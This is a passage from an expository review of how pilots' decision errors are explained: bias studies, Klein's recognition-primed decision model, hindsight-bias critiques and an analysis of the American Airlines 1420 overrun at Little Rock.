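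The difference in confidence was small, however, and some pilots may have raised their ratings afterwards to justify what they had done. How accurately they had judged the visibility was a better predictor. Those who continued overestimated it by 1.4 nautical miles on average, while the errors of those who diverted averaged zero. Wiegmann and Goh could classify 87% of the decisions correctly with a formula based on visibility estimates, self-rated skill and self-rated frequency of risk-taking. But they tested the formula on the same pilots they had used to build it, and guessing that everyone would continue would have been right 69% of the time.

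Many of these pilots may therefore have continued because they thought the weather was better than it was. Sorting errors by mental step would put this mistake under situation assessment. It could still be a bias if something led the pilots to misjudge the weather in a consistent direction.

### Confirmation bias

One possible explanation for pilot error is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Vector* (2022), the New Zealand aviation authority's magazine, warns that a pilot in worsening weather may search for signs that conditions are steady or improving.

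Walmsley tested this on 278 pilots with five scenarios. In each, a pilot needed to reach a nearby airfield, for example because a passenger felt sick, and a photograph showed doubtful weather ahead. Participants chose which of three pieces of evidence was most useful for deciding whether they could safely continue. Two were reassuring, such as a report that another aircraft had got through ten minutes earlier. The third was a warning, such as that the cloud base was too close to the ground.

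On average, the pilots chose the warning 1.78 times out of five, compared with about 1.67 expected by chance. This result doesn't support Walmsley's conclusion that they had an overwhelming preference for confirming evidence, because pilots with that preference would have chosen the warning less often than chance. *Alternative Facts in cognitive biases in visual pilots' weather-related decision making*, a published critique of the journal article based on this work, calls the gap between its results and interpretation "notorious" and asks whether the journal should retract it. Fradera (2016), in *Sorry to say, but your pilot's decisions are likely just as irrational*, more defensibly argues that pilots ought to put warnings first and that these pilots showed no sign of doing so.

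Pilots may also differ in a way the average does not show. If all 278 had picked at random, about 37 would never have chosen the warning and about one would have chosen it every time. In fact, 69 never chose it and 14 always did. So some pilots seem to look consistently for reassurance and others for trouble. Experience did not help, as the more experienced pilots chose the warning slightly less often than novices.

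Walmsley also studied anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first information received. Pilots who had read a favourable forecast judged the cloud higher and the visibility better than pilots who had read a poor one, though both groups saw the same view. This result is clearer, and it could explain some of the misjudged visibility in the simulator. But a forecast is real evidence about the weather, so relying on it is an error only if the pilot gives it too much weight.

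### The five hazardous attitudes

Since at least 1991 the FAA has taught pilots that five attitudes lead to bad decisions. Pilots fill in a questionnaire to find out which ones they are prone to, and memorise an "antidote" for each attitude to recite when they notice themselves thinking that way. Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, matches each attitude with an accident or incident in which the pilots carried on when they should have stopped.

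| Attitude | What the pilot thinks | Antidote | Rosser's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macho | I can show them how good I am | Taking chances is foolish | A US Air Force crew crashed on an instrument approach that they knew they were not authorised to fly |
| Impulsivity | I must do something now | Not so fast. Think first | A student caught by a gust forced the aircraft onto the runway instead of going around, and the propeller struck the ground |
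| Resignation | Nothing I do will matter | I'm not helpless. I can make a difference | With a flap fault in icing conditions, a first officer asked about going around and accepted the captain's refusal. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway |
| Invulnerability | Accidents happen to others | It could happen to me | An airline crew landed at Little Rock among thunderstorms, beyond their crosswind limit, and ran off the runway. The captain and ten passengers died |
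| Anti-authority | Rules are for other people | Follow the rules. They are usually right | An airline crew touched down at Burbank at 180 knots instead of 138 and ran off the runway |

Rosser concludes that the attitudes predisposed these pilots to continue. His position paper can't establish that, because he chose cases that had already gone wrong and didn't compare them with flights on which pilots held the same attitudes and turned back. He also inferred most of the attitudes from the behaviour they were meant to explain. For example, he classed the Burbank crew as anti-authority because they broke company rules, then used that attitude to explain why they broke them. The captain told investigators that he knew he had missed the limits for a stable approach but could not explain why he had not gone around. In Rosser's example of resignation, the captain decided to continue, although the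 first officer, the pilot with the resigned attitude, had suggested the safer course.

A 2006 study by Wetmore and Lu, which Rosser summarises, was more systematic. They picked 50 reports of fatal general aviation accidents at random and found more than one hazardous attitude in 37 of them. Pilots with several hazardous attitudes had accepted twice as many risk factors and made five times as many poor decisions. But Wetmore and Lu took both the attitudes and the decisions from the same reports, so a report that described a lot of bad behaviour would raise both counts.

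To find out whether attitudes predict behaviour, researchers have to measure them separately from the decision. Wiegmann and Goh came fairly close to doing this. The pilots who continued into the weather did not differ significantly from the others in their stated willingness to take risks, and they tended to report taking risks less often. A survey by Hunter and colleagues gives more support to the idea that pilots differ in lasting ways. According to *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* operations, pilots who had flown into cloud on a visual flight in the previous five years had the lowest scores on a test of pilot judgement. However, the test measured judgement rather than the five attitudes, and the pilots took it after the event.

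This evidence does not support using the five attitudes to predict which pilots will press on. The attitudes may still be a useful vocabulary if they help pilots notice what they are thinking. More specific beliefs may predict better, and *'Gathering Clouds' A Study of Plan Continuation, Risk, Rules, and Pilot Behaviour* investigated which beliefs distinguish pilots who would deliberately fly into cloud from those who would not.

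### Biased compared with what?

A biased choice is one that departs from some standard, and critics doubt that the usual standard, choosing the best option, makes sense in a cockpit. Methods for finding the best option require a full list of options, the probability of each outcome and time to compare them. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), calls such methods problematic in a fast-changing and risky environment, and accepts that a successful decision need not be optimal. A pilot who takes the first option that is good enough, which psychologists call satisficing, may be deciding well.

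Defenders of the bias view can answer that they often don't need to know the best choice. In the framing example, the pilot diverts under one description and presses on under another, so he has made an error whichever choice was better. Similarly, two hours already flown don't improve the weather ahead. Walmsley argues that the standard is clear for a visual pilot approaching cloud, because pilots know the rule and the danger, and the sound choice is to stay out.

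The answer works well for framing, where an experimenter can hold everything constant except the words. It is less convincing for an airline crew deciding whether to divert, because fuel, distance and weather change during the flight. An observer who sees the crew change its mind, or refuse to, can't easily tell bias from a reasonable response to new facts.

### Training, fixed limits and machines

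Teaching pilots about their biases has had little success so far. Walmsley encouraged 101 pilots to consider additional information before making a judgement, but this largely failed to reduce the biases he had studied. O'Hare and Owen suggest teaching pilots to reframe a diversion as a gain, which has some support from the 1995 experiment. Rosser recommends a decision checklist called FORDEC, in which pilots review the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits before deciding, then carry out the decision and check the result.

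A second remedy is to decide before the flight. Flight Safety Australia, CASA's magazine, recommends written personal minimums, along with checklists and standard procedures, as the best protection against bias. A pilot might write down that he will turn back if the cloud base falls below 2,000 feet. He sets that limit before he has flown hours he would hate to waste and before the airfield is in sight. This is probably the most sensible advice the bias view has produced, but it still depends on the pilot obeying the limit, and the Burbank captain did not obey his even though he knew he had missed it.

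Machines could help in two ways. A display could restate the choice, describing a diversion both as money lost and as danger avoided, so that each description offsets the other. The designer would have to choose the words carefully, since pilots may follow the machine's version without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. For pilots like those in Wiegmann and Goh's simulator, a plain measurement of visibility might help more. The machine could instead take over the decision, for instance by flying a go-around whenever an approach is outside its limits at a set height. If bias survives training and pilots ignore their own limits, the argument leads to this second option.

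People would still have to set the machine's limits, and they have biases too. Uyar and Paksoy (2020), in *Framing Effect in Safety Risk Probability Assessment*, asked 39 safety staff at business jet operators about the chance of missing an oil leak during a preflight check. Some rated how likely a pilot or technician was to miss the leak, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave an average of 1.55. Others rated how likely the pilot or technician was to find it, and their answers were equivalent to a rating of 2.12 for missing it. In a second study with 49 people, the wording shifted the ratings for two of five risks. Staff who set limits on the ground don't face the pilot's time pressure or sunk costs, but the wording of a question may still affect the limits they set.

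## Explaining expert choices by recognition and good-enough solutions

A captain who diverts to the first suitable airport he thinks of, without comparing it with any other, has taken a shortcut. On the bias view, errors come from shortcuts like this. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study how experienced people decide in real work, think the shortcut is usually the best method an expert has when time is short. They accept that it sometimes fails, but expect a slower, more thorough method to fail more often.

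### Bounded rationality and satisficing

The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people cannot choose in the way economic theory assumed. They don't know all their options or where each would lead, and even if they did, they couldn't work out the best one in time. Simon called this bounded rationality. People cope with it by satisficing, which means looking at options one at a time until they find one that is good enough. Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1993) adds that goals are often too vague for anyone to say which option is best, even afterwards.

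The formal alternative is to score every option on every criterion. In one common method, the decision maker gives each criterion a weight and rates each option on it:

score of an option = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

Suppose a captain with a failing hydraulic system can reach six airports and wants to compare them on eight factors, such as distance, weather and runway length. He needs 48 ratings, plus a weight for each factor. At five seconds for each rating or weight, that takes 4 minutes and 40 seconds before he has done any arithmetic, and he has to manage the aircraft at the same time. At seven nautical miles a minute, the aircraft flies about 33 miles while he does this, so his ratings for distance are out of date.

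Simpson cites an experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which training in formally comparing options improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but not under time pressure. The experiment therefore counts only against comparing options in a hurry.

Klein roughly agrees about when to compare options and when to take the first adequate one. He thinks it would probably be a mistake to compare options feature by feature when an engine fails near the end of a takeoff run, and equally a mistake to choose a nuclear waste site by taking the first one that seems adequate. Choosing an airport for a diversion falls in between. Klein describes a pilot who compares alternate airports two at a time and keeps the better of each pair, so he never has to hold more than two in mind.

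### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein is best known for a model of how experts can choose well without comparing options. They first recognize the situation as a familiar type, and so know which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people normally respond. If the situation is unfamiliar, they look for more information or try to think of a story that would explain what they see.

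He then imagines carrying out the normal response, a step Klein calls mental simulation. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes this as a fast run-through of the action and its consequences, without a full list of pros and cons. He acts if the plan works in his imagination, adjusts it if it nearly works, and tries the next most typical response if he can't repair it. In simple cases he skips the simulation. Simpson's example is a pilot who sees a pattern of instrument readings and weather and knows at once that ice is forming in the carburettor.

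Suppose that shortly after takeoff in a twin-engine airliner, the crew hears a bang, the nose swings left and the readings for the left engine drop. The captain recognises an engine failure. His goals are to keep control, keep climbing and land soon. The cues that matter are airspeed, height and the state of the right engine. He expects that engine to keep running normally. The usual response is to return to the departure airport.

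He imagines the return. The normal circuit turns left, towards hills that the aircraft may not clear on one engine, so he changes the plan to a right turn over the sea. He runs through it again, finds no problem and tells the controller, without ever listing every airport within range. If fog had since closed the runway, he would have rejected the return and considered an airport 15 minutes along the coast.

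His expectations also help him notice when he is wrong. If the right engine starts to lose power too, this is not an ordinary engine failure. Perhaps both engines have taken in birds, or the fuel is contaminated. He has to reassess the situation, and an airport 15 minutes away may now be too far.

### How often experts compare options

The model came from a study of firefighters, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these points, the commander recognised the situation and knew what to do. He compared two or more options at only 18 (just under 12%) and had to invent a response at the other 11. The commanders made about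 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They often decided in groups and sometimes took hours. This fits the model well, because the firefighters had little relevant experience and more time to think.

In another incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot but oddly quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern he expected.

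The 12% figure probably makes comparison look rarer than it is. When a commander couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have mistakenly tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They then counted the moment as a decision point. We wouldn't expect an expert to weigh a beginner's mistake as an option, so including these points raises the share of decisions attributed to recognition. On the other hand, the interviewers probed for comparison first and looked for other explanations only when they found none.

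Later studies gave less lopsided results. Klein's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) brings together figures from five studies, including the original one.

| Decision makers | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, original study | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study: experts | 48 | 58% |
| City fire commanders, second study: novices | 33 | 46% |
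| Forest fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The original study included trivial decisions, whereas the second covered only unusual ones. So for hard decisions, experts seem to rely on recognition a little more than half the time. That may be an underestimate, because the coders counted a decision as analytical if they found any sign of comparison, even one the person had abandoned. Experts used recognition more than novices did, as the model predicts, but with so few decisions in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

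All these studies depend on what people can report about their own thinking. Klein admits that he cannot rule out unconscious comparison, but he argues that anyone who claims it happens should have to prove it. The table also includes no pilots. Klein says the model describes commercial pilots too, and it probably does for many decisions, but the firmest numbers come from other jobs.

Some evidence doesn't rely on memory. Klein and others asked chess players of medium ability to think aloud about board positions, and the first moves the players mentioned were much better than chance. The model depends on this, because taking the first workable option is a good method only if good options tend to come to mind first.

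### Three sources of error

If recognition is normally sound, errors should come mainly from gaps in what the expert knows. Klein reviewed about 450 decision points from interviews with firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses. In 25 of them, the person admitted choosing wrongly. Klein traced 21 of these errors to lack of experience. In seven of the 21, the person had relied on an earlier case that resembled the current one but differed in an important way.

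During a simulated flight, the oil pressure in one engine fell almost to the point at which the crew would have had to shut the engine down. The flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after the systems on older airliners, reduced power instead. This cut the flow of fuel, which helps to cool the engine, so the temperature rose. He mistook the rise he had caused for a further sign that the oil system was failing, and shut the engine down.

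Klein's second source of error is lack of information. A busy crew may never look at the reading that would have changed its mind, or may not know that the reading matters. The third is poor mental simulation. The captain in the engine failure might imagine the turn but forget how slowly the aircraft now climbs. He might also stick with a plan by explaining away each sign that it isn't working.

"Lack of experience" is a fairly loose category. Almost anyone who chooses badly lacked some knowledge that would have helped, and the flight engineer had learned about fuel and cooling in training but forgotten it. The 25 cases also include only errors that people later recognised, so they leave out any expert who was wrong and never found out. More experience does not always help either, and it did not in Walmsley's weather scenarios.

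### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had done much to establish the bias view, worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

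Routine landings meet both conditions. The view of the runway, the speed and the rate of descent reliably predict the touchdown, and the pilot finds out within seconds how well he judged them. A short-haul pilot may do this a few hundred times a year. His feeling that an approach looks wrong is therefore worth acting on, even if he can't say what is wrong with it.

A rare emergency usually fails the second condition. The cues may be perfectly regular, because engines obey physics, but the pilot has had no chance to learn them. If a failure happens once in 100,000 flights, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in his career has about an 86% chance of never meeting it. Simulators can supply the missing practice, but only for failures that somebody has thought to program and that the simulator reproduces accurately.

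Some routine decisions are harder to learn from than they look. In the earlier example, where windshear catches one landing in fifty, a pilot who makes ten such landings has an 82% chance of completing all of them unharmed. He gets plenty of practice and prompt feedback, but nearly all of the feedback suggests that continuing is safe. A captain with excellent intuition about how to land may therefore still have poor intuition about whether to land.

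### Recognition in accident investigation

Accident investigators have adopted this way of explaining decisions, as two NTSB investigations more than 30 years apart show. On 14 November 1970, a DC-9 carrying the Marshall University football team crashed on approach to Huntington, West Virginia, killing all 75 people on board. The pilots had descended below the minimum height for the approach without seeing the runway. Investigators had a recording of the pilots discussing the weather and visibility, but did not examine why they had decided to continue. The investigators could not determine why the pilots had descended too low, and considered misuse of the instruments and an altimeter error the most likely explanations.

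In June 2003, the charter fishing boat Taki-Tooo capsized while crossing a shallow bar at the mouth of Tillamook Bay in Oregon. The captain and ten passengers died. Although there were no recordings, the investigators reported a good deal about the captain's decision to cross. They found that he had followed the weather forecasts closely and had waited about half an hour at the bar while three other boats crossed ahead of him. The last was much like his own, with a slightly less powerful engine. He had worked in the area for more than 26 years and had probably crossed in similar seas many times. His passengers had asked for him personally.

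The investigators found no evidence that tiredness, illness or money explained the decision. They concluded that his past crossings, the other boats' success and his passengers' request had probably influenced him. On this account, he decided to cross because the sea looked like ones he had managed before, and did not weigh crossing against going back.

Research on naturalistic decision making, most of which appeared between the two accidents, probably explains part of the difference. But the comparison is a little unfair to the Huntington investigators. If an altimeter misled the pilots, they may not have known they were too low, in which case they never decided to descend further and the investigators had no such decision to explain. The account of the boat captain is also less certain than it sounds, because nobody could ask him what he had been thinking, and a wish not to disappoint passengers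 is a social pressure that has little to do with recognition.

### Can the model explain failures?

If the boat captain had turned back, investigators could have credited that decision to the same 26 years of experience. The psychologist Michael Doherty raised this kind of objection in 1993, when he asked whether the naturalistic approach could ever explain bad decisions. Its methods are designed to describe what experts do, and a description doesn't show whether they did it well. A model that can attribute good choices to experience and bad ones to a lack of it risks fitting any outcome.

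Klein replies that each part of the method can fail in its own way. An expert may match the situation on the wrong features, recall a misleading case or imagine the outcome badly. Marvin Cohen, a researcher on decision aids, described how the last of these errors can develop. A person can reasonably blame one odd reading, and perhaps a second, on a faulty gauge. But under stress he may lose count of the readings he has explained away, and so keep a story he should have dropped. A defender of the bias view could fairly call this confirmation bias under another name, although on Cohen's account each step may have been sensible.

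This reply helps explain a failure only after it has happened. The two conditions from 2009 are more useful because someone can check them beforehand. If a pilot has never practised an emergency, or has learned from misleading feedback, the model predicts that his recognition will be unreliable.

Klein also applied his approach to the Vincennes disaster. In July 1988, this US cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the ship's crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although it was climbing. Several behavioural scientists told a congressional committee that bias was to blame. One version of this explanation is that the crew expected an attack and therefore perceived the aircraft as attacking.

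Klein thinks the ship's captain was trying to find a story that fitted the facts as he had them. A hostile fighter, unlike an airliner, would explain why the aircraft had ignored radio warnings, strayed from the middle of the air corridor and apparently begun to descend. His reasoning was sound, but one of the facts was false. Chipman, Klein and Swets (1990), in *A New Look at Decision Making*, a set of conference talks, add that the incident lasted seven minutes, and doubt that anyone could have put sensible numbers on the probabilities and potential harms in that time.

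Klein blames the displays for the crew's mistake about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. They showed altitude as a four-digit number among many others, with no trend, so a crew member in a noisy room had to watch it for perhaps five to ten seconds to tell which way it was changing. This explanation is at least as plausible as bias. But Klein also thinks the ship would probably have fired even if the crew had read the altitude correctly, because the aircraft kept approaching and did not answer.

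### Machines that support recognition

If most of an expert's skill lies in recognising the situation, a machine can help most by showing the relevant cues early and in a form that makes the pattern obvious. Klein describes three airline crews dealing with a fuel leak in a simulator. All three flight engineers found the leak by comparing the fuel gauges, which showed how much fuel was left but not how quickly the amount was changing. None could estimate accurately how fast the fuel was escaping, and none noticed when the leak stopped, so the pilots continued measures they no longer needed. Orasanu and Martin classified errors and reached the same advice, that displays should show trends, which is some reason to trust it.

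Klein also suggests that displays should keep a history of events and mark when the operator changed a control. He was writing about a chemical plant, but the idea also applies to the flight engineer with the oil problem. If the display had marked when the engineer reduced power, he could have seen that the temperature began to rise just afterwards.

Designers of such displays have to find out which cues experts actually use, and manuals may not mention them. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of 22 experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them, and some of the signs they relied on had not appeared in the nursing literature.

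The naturalistic view is more wary of machines that recommend an action. Pilots who recognise a situation themselves also know what should happen next and what would show that the plan was failing. A machine's advice may come without this knowledge, and Klein suggests that the machine should give the background to whatever it recommends. If a screen names a diversion airport while the captain is still working out what is wrong, the captain may start judging that option before understanding the problem. Klein reports that operators avoided many earlier aids based on formal comparison because the operators did not think in the way the aids required. Whether recommendations make pilots' decisions worse has to be tested by experiment.

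Cohen proposed a compromise in a talk included by Chipman and colleagues. The designer starts with the way users already solve the problem, then adds protection against that method's weak points. Cohen developed such aids for submarine officers. The aids tracked the officers' assumptions and warned them when changing an assumption would significantly change the implications. In a cockpit, such an aid might let the crew plan on the forecast wind and alert them only if a slightly stronger headwind would leave the aircraft short of fuel.

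These designs suit people who already know the patterns. Klein advises against filling the screen with reminders for the inexperienced, because they add clutter and irritate experts. But even a captain with 20,000 hours, who is an expert at landing, is close to a novice in his first double engine failure. A display that leaves him to think in his own way will help him least then, because he has no familiar pattern to recognise.

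## The objection that error is judged with hindsight

Klein traced most of the 25 bad decisions he studied to lack of experience, but the people involved had already told him they chose wrongly. Researchers who sort errors by mental step, or explain them by bias, also begin with an error somebody has already identified. A fourth group objects to this starting point. They think people call a decision an error because they know how it turned out, and then stop asking why it seemed reasonable at the time.

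### Where an investigation stops

Accidents seldom have a single cause, but an investigator who works backwards from the wreckage soon finds someone, often a pilot, who could have acted differently. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and the anaesthetist Richard Cook argue that the search for causes tends to end with that person. The organisation then retrains or removes the pilot, tells the others to try harder and adds procedures or automation, but whatever made the error likely is still there for the next crew.

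*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes blaming an outcome on someone's error as a social and psychological process, not an objective technical one. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2017), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts an "old view", in which investigators explain a failure by looking for bad judgements, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom of deeper trouble and the investigator's job is to find out how people's decisions made sense to them in the circumstances. Elsewhere, Dekker calls human error "a judgment made in hindsight".

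Investigators' expectations also affect what they find. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", a phrase Reiman and Rollenhagen quote. The NTSB's 1994 study is a fair example, since its rule was to reword continued descents as failures to go around, which was bound to produce many such failures.

The critics' best example is the 1947 work of the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones. Investigators had attributed a number of US military crashes to pilot error because the aircraft were flyable and other pilots flew them successfully. Fitts and Jones collected 460 "pilot-error" experiences with aircraft controls, also studied how pilots misread instruments, and found that the errors resulted from the design of the cockpit. Pilots quite often misread a dial or moved the wrong control, especially when they were busy. They usually noticed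 in time, and an accident normally required some other misfortune as well.

Suppose the levers for the flaps and landing gear have the same shape and sit side by side. Sooner or later a pilot will pull the wrong one. If the air force dismisses him, another pilot will make the same mistake. Changing the shape of one lever would make the mistake rarer for all pilots.

This argument is convincing for slips and misreadings. It is harder to apply to decisions, because a captain who continues towards a storm means to do so, unlike a pilot who grabs the wrong lever. To extend it to decisions, the critics have to explain how a sensible person could intend something that looks foolish afterwards.

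### Local rationality

Their explanation is local rationality, the principle that people's actions make sense given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. It builds on Simon's idea of bounded rationality and emphasizes conflicting goals and knowledge that people have but don't call to mind. "Rational" means only that people used what they knew to pursue what they wanted, so their choice may still have been wrong or against procedure.

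Woods and Cook think reviewers who know the outcome forget the limits of pilots' memory, attention and foresight. Such reviewers assume a pilot who once learned a fact could recall it at any moment, although the flight engineer Klein describes forgot how fuel cools an engine. They assume a pilot must have noticed any reading that was on the panel. Because they know which goal turned out to matter most, they assume this was obvious beforehand.

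The crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989 shows how goals can conflict. The aircraft could carry all the waiting passengers or enough fuel for the whole trip, but not both. The captain chose to leave some passengers behind, but the company overruled him and had him take less fuel and stop at Dryden for more. Freezing rain began while he was there. His auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment for restarting jet engines, so he had to keep an engine running while refuelling, and safety rules forbade de-icing the wings in that condition. If he stayed, he would strand a full load of passengers, disrupt the schedule and perhaps face sanctions from his employer. He took off after further delays, and the aircraft crashed because of ice on the wings.

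People at first blamed the pilot, who seemed to have recklessly ignored obvious threats. The four-volume official inquiry set out how the airline, its parent company and the regulator had helped put him in that position. This is a much better explanation than recklessness, and it identifies more things to fix. But the takeoff was still not a good choice, because it put everyone on board at risk, when staying on the ground would have lost only money and goodwill.

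### How the outcome changes the verdict

Psychologists have measured how much people's judgements change when they know the outcome. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57%. Woods and Cook report that this hindsight bias persists when people are told to ignore the outcome, and even when they are warned about the bias. People also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they knew themselves.

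In a second group of experiments, people judge whether a decision was a good one. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney had 112 anaesthetists review the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The reviewers rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent. They resemble accident investigators more closely than Fischhoff's readers do, because they were experts judging people in their own profession.

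It isn't always a mistake to learn from an outcome, however. Take the earlier windshear example, and suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the odds of disaster were 1 in 50 and a 90% chance that they were 1 in 10 million. After a crash, the probability that the odds were 1 in 50 is:

(0.1 × 1/50) / (0.1 × 1/50 + 0.9 × 1/10,000,000) ≈ 0.99996

Someone judging the crew after a crash should be almost certain that the flight was dangerous. But the crash is much weaker evidence that the crew could have known this, and hindsight bias makes the two easy to confuse.

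### How often crews fly through storms

Orasanu and Martin admitted that nobody knows how often crews continue in similar conditions unharmed. Investigators would lack this information even if they could forget the outcome. Accident files also leave out the cases in which crews prevented an accident. Cook (1998) writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that the people doing the work block most of the developing failures that reach them.

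Research on thunderstorms partly answers this objection. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) compared weather radar data with the tracks of aircraft arriving at two Dallas airports. The data covered 63 hours over nine stormy days in 1997. About 4,300 aircraft arrived in that time, and 1,279 of them met storm cells, some more than once.

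Aircraft more than 25 km from their destination flew through heavy weather in 157 of 611 encounters (26%). Within 25 km, they flew through it in 266 of 297 (90%). Far from the airport, pilots nearly always avoided intense storms and flew through weaker ones. Nearer the airport, storm intensity seemed to make no difference, and some pilots flew through storms at level 5 on a six-level scale.

Aircraft close behind another were more likely to go through heavy weather (56%) than those with no aircraft ahead of them on the route in the previous ten minutes (26%). Aircraft running late went through it in 51% of encounters, compared with 15% for the others. The difference for late aircraft fits the bias view, but storms also delay flights, so the late aircraft may have met different weather.

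Rhoda and Pawlak did not interview the pilots, but they suggest several reasons why pilots behave differently near the airport. An aircraft that turns aside there may lose its place in the landing queue and have to fly much further. The crew is busier, and its radar picks up more clutter near the ground. Pilots can also hear the crews ahead of them on the radio, which is a fairly good reason because those crews have just flown through the storm.

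Later work suggests that Dallas was not an isolated case. In *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee*, Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002) describe it as surprising but documented that airliners frequently fly through storms near their destination. Lin and Balakrishnan (2013) found that pilots typically avoid hazardous weather, though some still cross severe cells.

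The Dallas data show that the practice was common, but not that it was safe. Rhoda and Pawlak mention no crashes among the 266 encounters near the airport. Even if each encounter had carried a 1 in 100 risk of a crash, there would still have been about a 7% chance (0.99^266) of seeing none.

### American Airlines flight 1420

On 1 June 1999 an American Airlines MD-82 with 145 people on board landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, during a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. Rosser used this accident to illustrate invulnerability. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001) contains enough detail to compare all four views of error.

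The flight left Dallas/Fort Worth at 10:40 pm, more than two hours late. The captain had over 10,000 flying hours and was also a chief pilot. The first officer had about 4,300 hours, but only 182 of them flying this type for American. By the time they reached Little Rock, the captain had been awake for more than 16 hours. They had enough fuel to wait for the storm to pass, or to divert to Nashville or back to Dallas/Fort Worth.

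| Time (pm) | What the crew knew or heard | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:54 | The dispatcher warned of storms around Little Rock and suggested hurrying to beat them | Acknowledged the message. The first officer later said that they never discussed delaying or diverting |
| 11:34 | A storm northwest of the airport was moving through the area, with gusts of 44 knots. To the crew it looked about 15 miles from the airport | Continued, thinking that they had "some time" |
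| 11:36 | The captain remembered a crosswind limit of 20 knots on a wet runway, and the first officer remembered 25 | The first officer took out the manual, and the captain signalled him to put it away |
| 11:39 | The controller gave a windshear alert, and the wind had shifted | Asked for runway 4R, to land into the wind. This meant turning away, so for about seven minutes their radar could not show precisely where the storm was relative to the airport |
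| 11:42–11:44 | A second part of the storm was crossing the airport, and cloud hid the field | Tried a visual approach, lost sight of the airport and changed to an instrument approach |
| 11:46–11:47 | Heavy rain at the airport and visibility below a mile. The wind was from 350° at 30 knots, gusting to 45 | Continued. The first officer repeated the wind direction as 030° |
| 11:47:53–11:48 | The controller gave a second windshear alert, again with wind from 350°. Visibility along the runway fell to 1,600 feet | Added 20 knots to the approach speed and continued |
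| 11:49–11:50 | Both pilots reported seeing the runway, and then the aircraft drifted off course | Continued. The first officer later recalled saying "go around", but not loudly |

The aircraft touched down at 11:50:20 at 160 knots. The spoilers, panels on the wings that press an aircraft's weight onto its wheels after landing, did not rise, and the cockpit recording contains no sign that either pilot had armed them. The aircraft left the runway at 97 knots and hit a structure supporting the approach lights.

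The wind direction matters because American had a limit on crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway. Crosswind is the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway. Runway 4R points to about 40°, so the two versions of the 11:47 report give very different results:

As the controller gave it: 30 × sin 50° ≈ 23 knots, rising to 45 × sin 50° ≈ 34 knots in gusts

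As the first officer repeated it: 45 × sin 10° ≈ 8 knots

The captain's limit of 20 knots was correct for a wet runway, but lower limits applied in poor visibility. The limit was 15 knots when visibility along the runway was below 4,000 feet, and 10 knots when it was below 1,800 feet.

The NTSB accepted that during the descent the crew "could have reasonably believed" that they would reach the airport before the storm. It thought they might still have believed this at 11:47, when some crews would have continued and others would have waited or diverted. But it concluded that by the second windshear alert, two and a half minutes before touchdown, they should have recognised that the crosswind was over the limit and that they should not continue the approach.

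Researchers who sort errors by mental step would find several here. The crew misjudged how soon the storm would arrive and got the wind direction wrong, both errors of situation assessment. When they heard the correct wind again, they didn't apply the crosswind rule, an error in choosing a course of action. Failing to arm the spoilers was probably a lapse. On this view, a machine should work out the crosswind from each report and display it beside the limit for the current visibility. It could also compare the storm's expected arrival time with the aircraft's.

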